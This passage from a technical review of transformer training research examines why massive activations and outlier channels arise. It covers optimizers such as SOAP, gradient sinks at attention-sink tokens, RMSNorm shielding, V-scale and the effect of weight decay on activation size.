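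An optimizer called SOAP avoids this trade-off. Like OrthoAdam, it runs Adam in rotated coordinates, but it derives the rotation from the gradients instead of choosing it at random. He and colleagues also designed the Outlier Protected block, which removes the normalization layers. To keep training stable without them, it shrinks what each block adds to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys. The table compares these changes in a model with 125 million weights:

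| Block and optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | After 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, AdamW with larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected, AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP and the new block each removed most of the damage from rounding, and perplexity before rounding also improved. The larger ε lowered kurtosis but made the rounded model worse. Removing dropout raised kurtosis in every architecture, although Ahmadian and colleagues had found that more dropout made models harder to round.

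The Outlier Protected block also worked in a model with seven billion weights, where it kept kurtosis under 10 with ordinary AdamW and matched the standard model's loss over six billion tokens of training.

He and colleagues also connect outlier channels with tokens becoming too similar. Let X be a grid of n tokens and d channels, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. The matrix XᵀX compares channels, XXᵀ compares tokens, and the squares of their entries have the same sum. Separating out the diagonal of XᵀX gives

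n²d · kurtosis + (squared overlaps between different channels) = (squared overlaps between all pairs of tokens)

The right side is nd² if the tokens' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and n²d² if they are identical. More similar tokens therefore require higher kurtosis, more overlap between channels, or both. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the layer with the most extreme kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. The equation does not show whether similar tokens cause high kurtosis or the reverse, since one channel that is large at every token is enough to make the tokens similar.

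Park and colleagues applied the optimizer approach at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025). McClendon and colleagues report that Park's team replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favoring individual channels, and trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Outliers can therefore be avoided in long training runs as well as short ones.

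### Gradients that pile up at the sink

These results better explain why the first token's vector has its length concentrated in a few channels than why the vector is so long. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the cause of that length in the backward pass, which computes gradients from the loss back to the earlier blocks.

A head's output at token i is yᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ. If the sink is the first token, a small change δ in its value vector v₁ changes the output at every token i by Aᵢ₁δ. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Adding up the effects gives an exact identity:

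gradient for v₁ = A₁₁g₁ + A₂₁g₂ + … + A_T₁g_T

The gradient for a token's value vector is a sum of the gradients at the positions that attend to it, weighted by their attention. Suppose that all 4,096 tokens of a text give the first token 90% of their attention. Its weights then add up to 3,686, while the average token's add up to 1. The first token's value vector may be close to zero, but changing it would alter the output at thousands of positions, so the loss is very sensitive to it. Chen, Lin and Yao call such a token a gradient sink.

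How much the gradients accumulate depends on how well they agree. Write each gᵢ as a shared part μ plus a random part whose expected squared length is at most σ². With M as the sum of the attention weights on the sink and S as the sum of their squares, they prove that

M²‖μ‖² ≤ expected squared length of the gradient ≤ M²‖μ‖² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

where ρ limits how strongly the random parts at different tokens can be correlated. In the example, the shared part grows 3,686-fold. Uncorrelated random parts partly cancel and grow only about 58-fold.

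Chen, Lin and Yao measured the gradient at the normalized input to each attention block and compared the first token with the next 31. In their own models and in four released ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as large. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. The first token's query contributed nothing, because the first token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

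### How a large value shields a token

Before this gradient reaches the residual stream, it passes back through RMSNorm. Ignoring the learned scale factors, let r = RMS(h), let g be the gradient at the output, and let ĥ be h scaled to length 1. Differentiating h/r gives

gradient for h = (g − (ĥ · g)ĥ) / r

The subtraction removes the part of g that points along h, because RMSNorm ignores changes in length. What remains cannot be longer than g, so

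length of the gradient for h ≤ γ_max ‖g‖ / r

where γ_max is the largest learned scale factor. A longer vector thus lets through a smaller gradient, because adding the same small amount to a longer vector turns it by a smaller angle.

For an ordinary token with activations of 0.2 and scale factors of 1, the limit is 5 times the incoming gradient. For LLaMA2-7B's spike token, with a size of 47.6, the limit is 0.021 times the incoming gradient, about 240 times lower than for the ordinary token. This more than offsets a gradient 10 to 100 times as large as at other tokens.

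As the two large values grow, the limit on the returning gradient keeps falling even after their effect on the next block's input has levelled off. Raising them from 262 and 155 to 2,622 and 1,547 changes that input very little but cuts the limit to a tenth. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao measured, attention amplified gradients most at first tokens with massive activations, and RMSNorm then reduced them most at the same tokens. The overall gradient in the residual stream changed little from one block to the next.

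McClendon and colleagues tested the 1/r relation by removing large channels one at a time from their 51-million-weight model. The product of the sink token's gradient and its root-mean-square size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing even the largest channel changed the token's size by only about 5%. The shielding therefore depends on the length of the whole vector and would be just as strong if that length were spread over many channels, so Adam again remains the explanation for its concentration in single channels.

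The bound gives a size that is sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen level, but it doesn't show that the size is necessary. It also doesn't explain why training would produce that size, since an optimizer is designed to reduce the loss, not the gradients. One possible reason is that the gradient passed back through RMSNorm is always perpendicular to the input vector, and a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 4 units in a perpendicular direction ends up with length 5. Large gradients would then lengthen the vector until its size weakened them. This is an inference, and only approximate because training adjusts the weights and not the residual stream itself.

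### Weakening the gradient without removing the sink

If massive activations are a response to gradient sinks, weakening the gradient at the sink should shrink them even when the attention sink remains. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which replaces each value vector v by

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where each head learns its own C. A value vector whose squared length is nine times C keeps 90% of its length. One whose squared length is a ninth of C, as a sink's might be, keeps 10%. The gradients shrink in a similar way. For the small vector, V-scale passes back 10% of the gradient in sideways directions and 28% along the vector, while for the large one it passes back 90% and 108%. The attention scores depend only on queries and keys, so V-scale does not alter them directly.

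In a model with 300 million weights, V-scale reduced the typical gradient at the first token from 40.3 times that of its neighbors to 5.6 times. Attention sinks stayed strong, but the first token's activations became clearly smaller. The same happened in a model with a billion weights. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, which might have caused the effect. So Chen, Lin and Yao trained a control that left every value vector unchanged in the forward pass and applied V-scale's derivative only in the backward pass. The first token's activations shrank about as much as with V-scale, and many heads still had sinks. This is the best evidence that gradients help make the activations large, because the control computes its predictions the same way as a standard model. But they ran it only in the 300-million-weight model.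 The control's altered gradients also no longer match its loss exactly, which could have affected training in other ways.

Gates on attention heads also weaken the gradient that returns to the sink. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, Kim and colleagues found that gating reduced the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.67 times the other tokens' average, and the largest activation from 320 to 67.4. Gating also reduced average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, so we cannot tell from this result alone how much of the drop in the largest activation came from the weaker gradient and how much from the weaker sink. The result still helps explain why gates can shrink massive activations much more than they would just by making sinks unnecessary.

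### Weight decay as a standing charge

Weight decay is the closest thing to a running cost in ordinary training, because a block can keep producing a large activation only if the gradient keeps rebuilding the weights behind it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed this and other training settings in their models with seven billion weights:

| Change from the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
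|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Longer memory in Adam's v | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation was more than three times as large and perplexity was slightly worse, so any benefit from the extra size was evidently too small to offset the other effects of removing weight decay. Every other change in the table made the largest activation smaller, and doubling the training text was the only one that improved perplexity.

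In the last row, the largest activation halved with twice as much training text, although the model improved and more of its heads had sinks. This is evidence against the idea that the values simply drift upwards.

McClendon and colleagues tested weight decay more directly by continuing to train their small model for 8,000 steps from a checkpoint near the peak of its massive activation. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. The massive activation itself was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

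They then varied the strength of the decay, λ, over 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the peak earlier and lower, with its height roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2). By this rule, the peak at 0.05 should be about 2.8 times as high as at 0.4. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the experiment.

### Deriving the square-root law

To explain this result, McClendon and colleagues consider the weights w that write into the channel with the massive activation, and assume that the activation's size m is proportional to ‖w‖. With u for the step direction that Adam computes from the gradient, AdamW's update is

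w ← w − η(u + λw)

Squaring both sides and dropping the terms in η², which are small when the learning rate is small, gives the change in squared length:

change in ‖w‖² ≈ −2η(w · u + λ‖w‖²)

The weights grow as long as the optimizer's outward push is stronger than the decay. Define the push relative to the weights' size as G = −(w · u) / ‖w‖². Growth then stops when

G = λ

The next assumption is that the push itself, ‖w‖G, follows a power law cm^q. Since ‖w‖ is proportional to m, G is proportional to m^(q−1), and the balance gives

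m_peak ∝ λ^(−1/(1−q))

The measured exponent of about −1/2 requires q = −1, which means the push is inversely proportional to the activation's size. A push proportional to 1/‖w‖ also makes ‖w‖ grow with the square root of time, which matches a separate measurement of its growth before the peak.

This is the first evidence for the prediction that extreme values shrink gradually as the penalty on them becomes stronger. The earlier toy calculation assumed that a massive activation was useful only for outweighing the rest of its vector, and it gave an exponent of −1/3 for a penalty on squared values. Weight decay acts like a penalty on squared weights, but the measured exponent is more negative. The two exponents are not strictly comparable, because G describes Adam's rescaled step rather than the slope of the loss.

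In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient's relative push on the weights behind large channels was about 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight decay of 0.01. After Adam divided the gradient by its typical size, the push on these weights exceeded the decay, while the push on randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. Large channels survive because Adam amplifies a weak but persistent gradient, as in the two-weight example.

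The derivation has several limits:

- **The exponent is fitted.** McClendon and colleagues chose q to match the sweep, which covers four decay strengths in one small model.
- **Another balance gives the same exponent.** If the optimizer's steps are perpendicular to w, each adds η²‖u‖² to the squared length while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These cancel when ‖w‖ = ‖u‖√(η/2λ), which also falls as λ^(−1/2). The derivation above drops this term, so the exponent alone does not reveal what makes the weights grow.
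- **It covers only the rise and the peak.** At λ = 0.1, ‖w‖ kept growing from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined, because the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.
- **It may not carry over to Llama models.** If the gate and up weights in a SwiGLU block grow together with those in W_down, the output rises roughly with the cube of their size. Making an activation ten times larger would then take weights only 2.2 times larger, so weight decay would be a weaker charge on activations.

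Weight decay also differs from an energy budget because it shrinks a weight whether or not any token uses it. A neuron uses more energy when it fires, but a block that produces a value of 2,622 at one token in 4,096 is subject to the same decay as one that produces it at every token.

### Is it only drift?

Training reacts to changes in the size of massive activations, which it should not do if they grew only because nothing stopped them. McClendon and colleagues set the weights that produce the largest channel to zero in one run and doubled them in another. Within 200 to 300 steps, training partly restored the missing activation, and it shrank the enlarged one when the activation's size was already declining. Both reactions occurred even without weight decay, so something else also regulates the size.

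Training seems to regulate the length of the token's vector. It corrected 73% of the excess when one channel was doubled, and 71% when 16 channels were enlarged by a smaller factor that raised the total size equally. Chance largely determines which channels carry the length. Three training runs of Pythia-410M from different random starting points had no channels in common among their top three, and in the run that McClendon and colleagues followed, the top channels had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

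Some results don't fit the gradient account easily. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' models, leaving short contexts out of the loss removed most sinks but made massive activations larger. Fewer sinks should normally mean less gradient accumulating at the first token, though nobody measured the gradients in those models. Large activations also occur in networks without attention. Models can also train well without shielding, since those with Dynamic Tanh can have many sinks and normal perplexity without massive activations. Tanh flattens only the channel that holds a large value, so that value cannot shield the token's other channels.

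Making massive activations larger therefore does almost no harm in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it weakens the gradients that attention sinks receive. A finished model receives no gradients, so most of the last tenfold increase in the size of its massive activations probably no longer serves any purpose.
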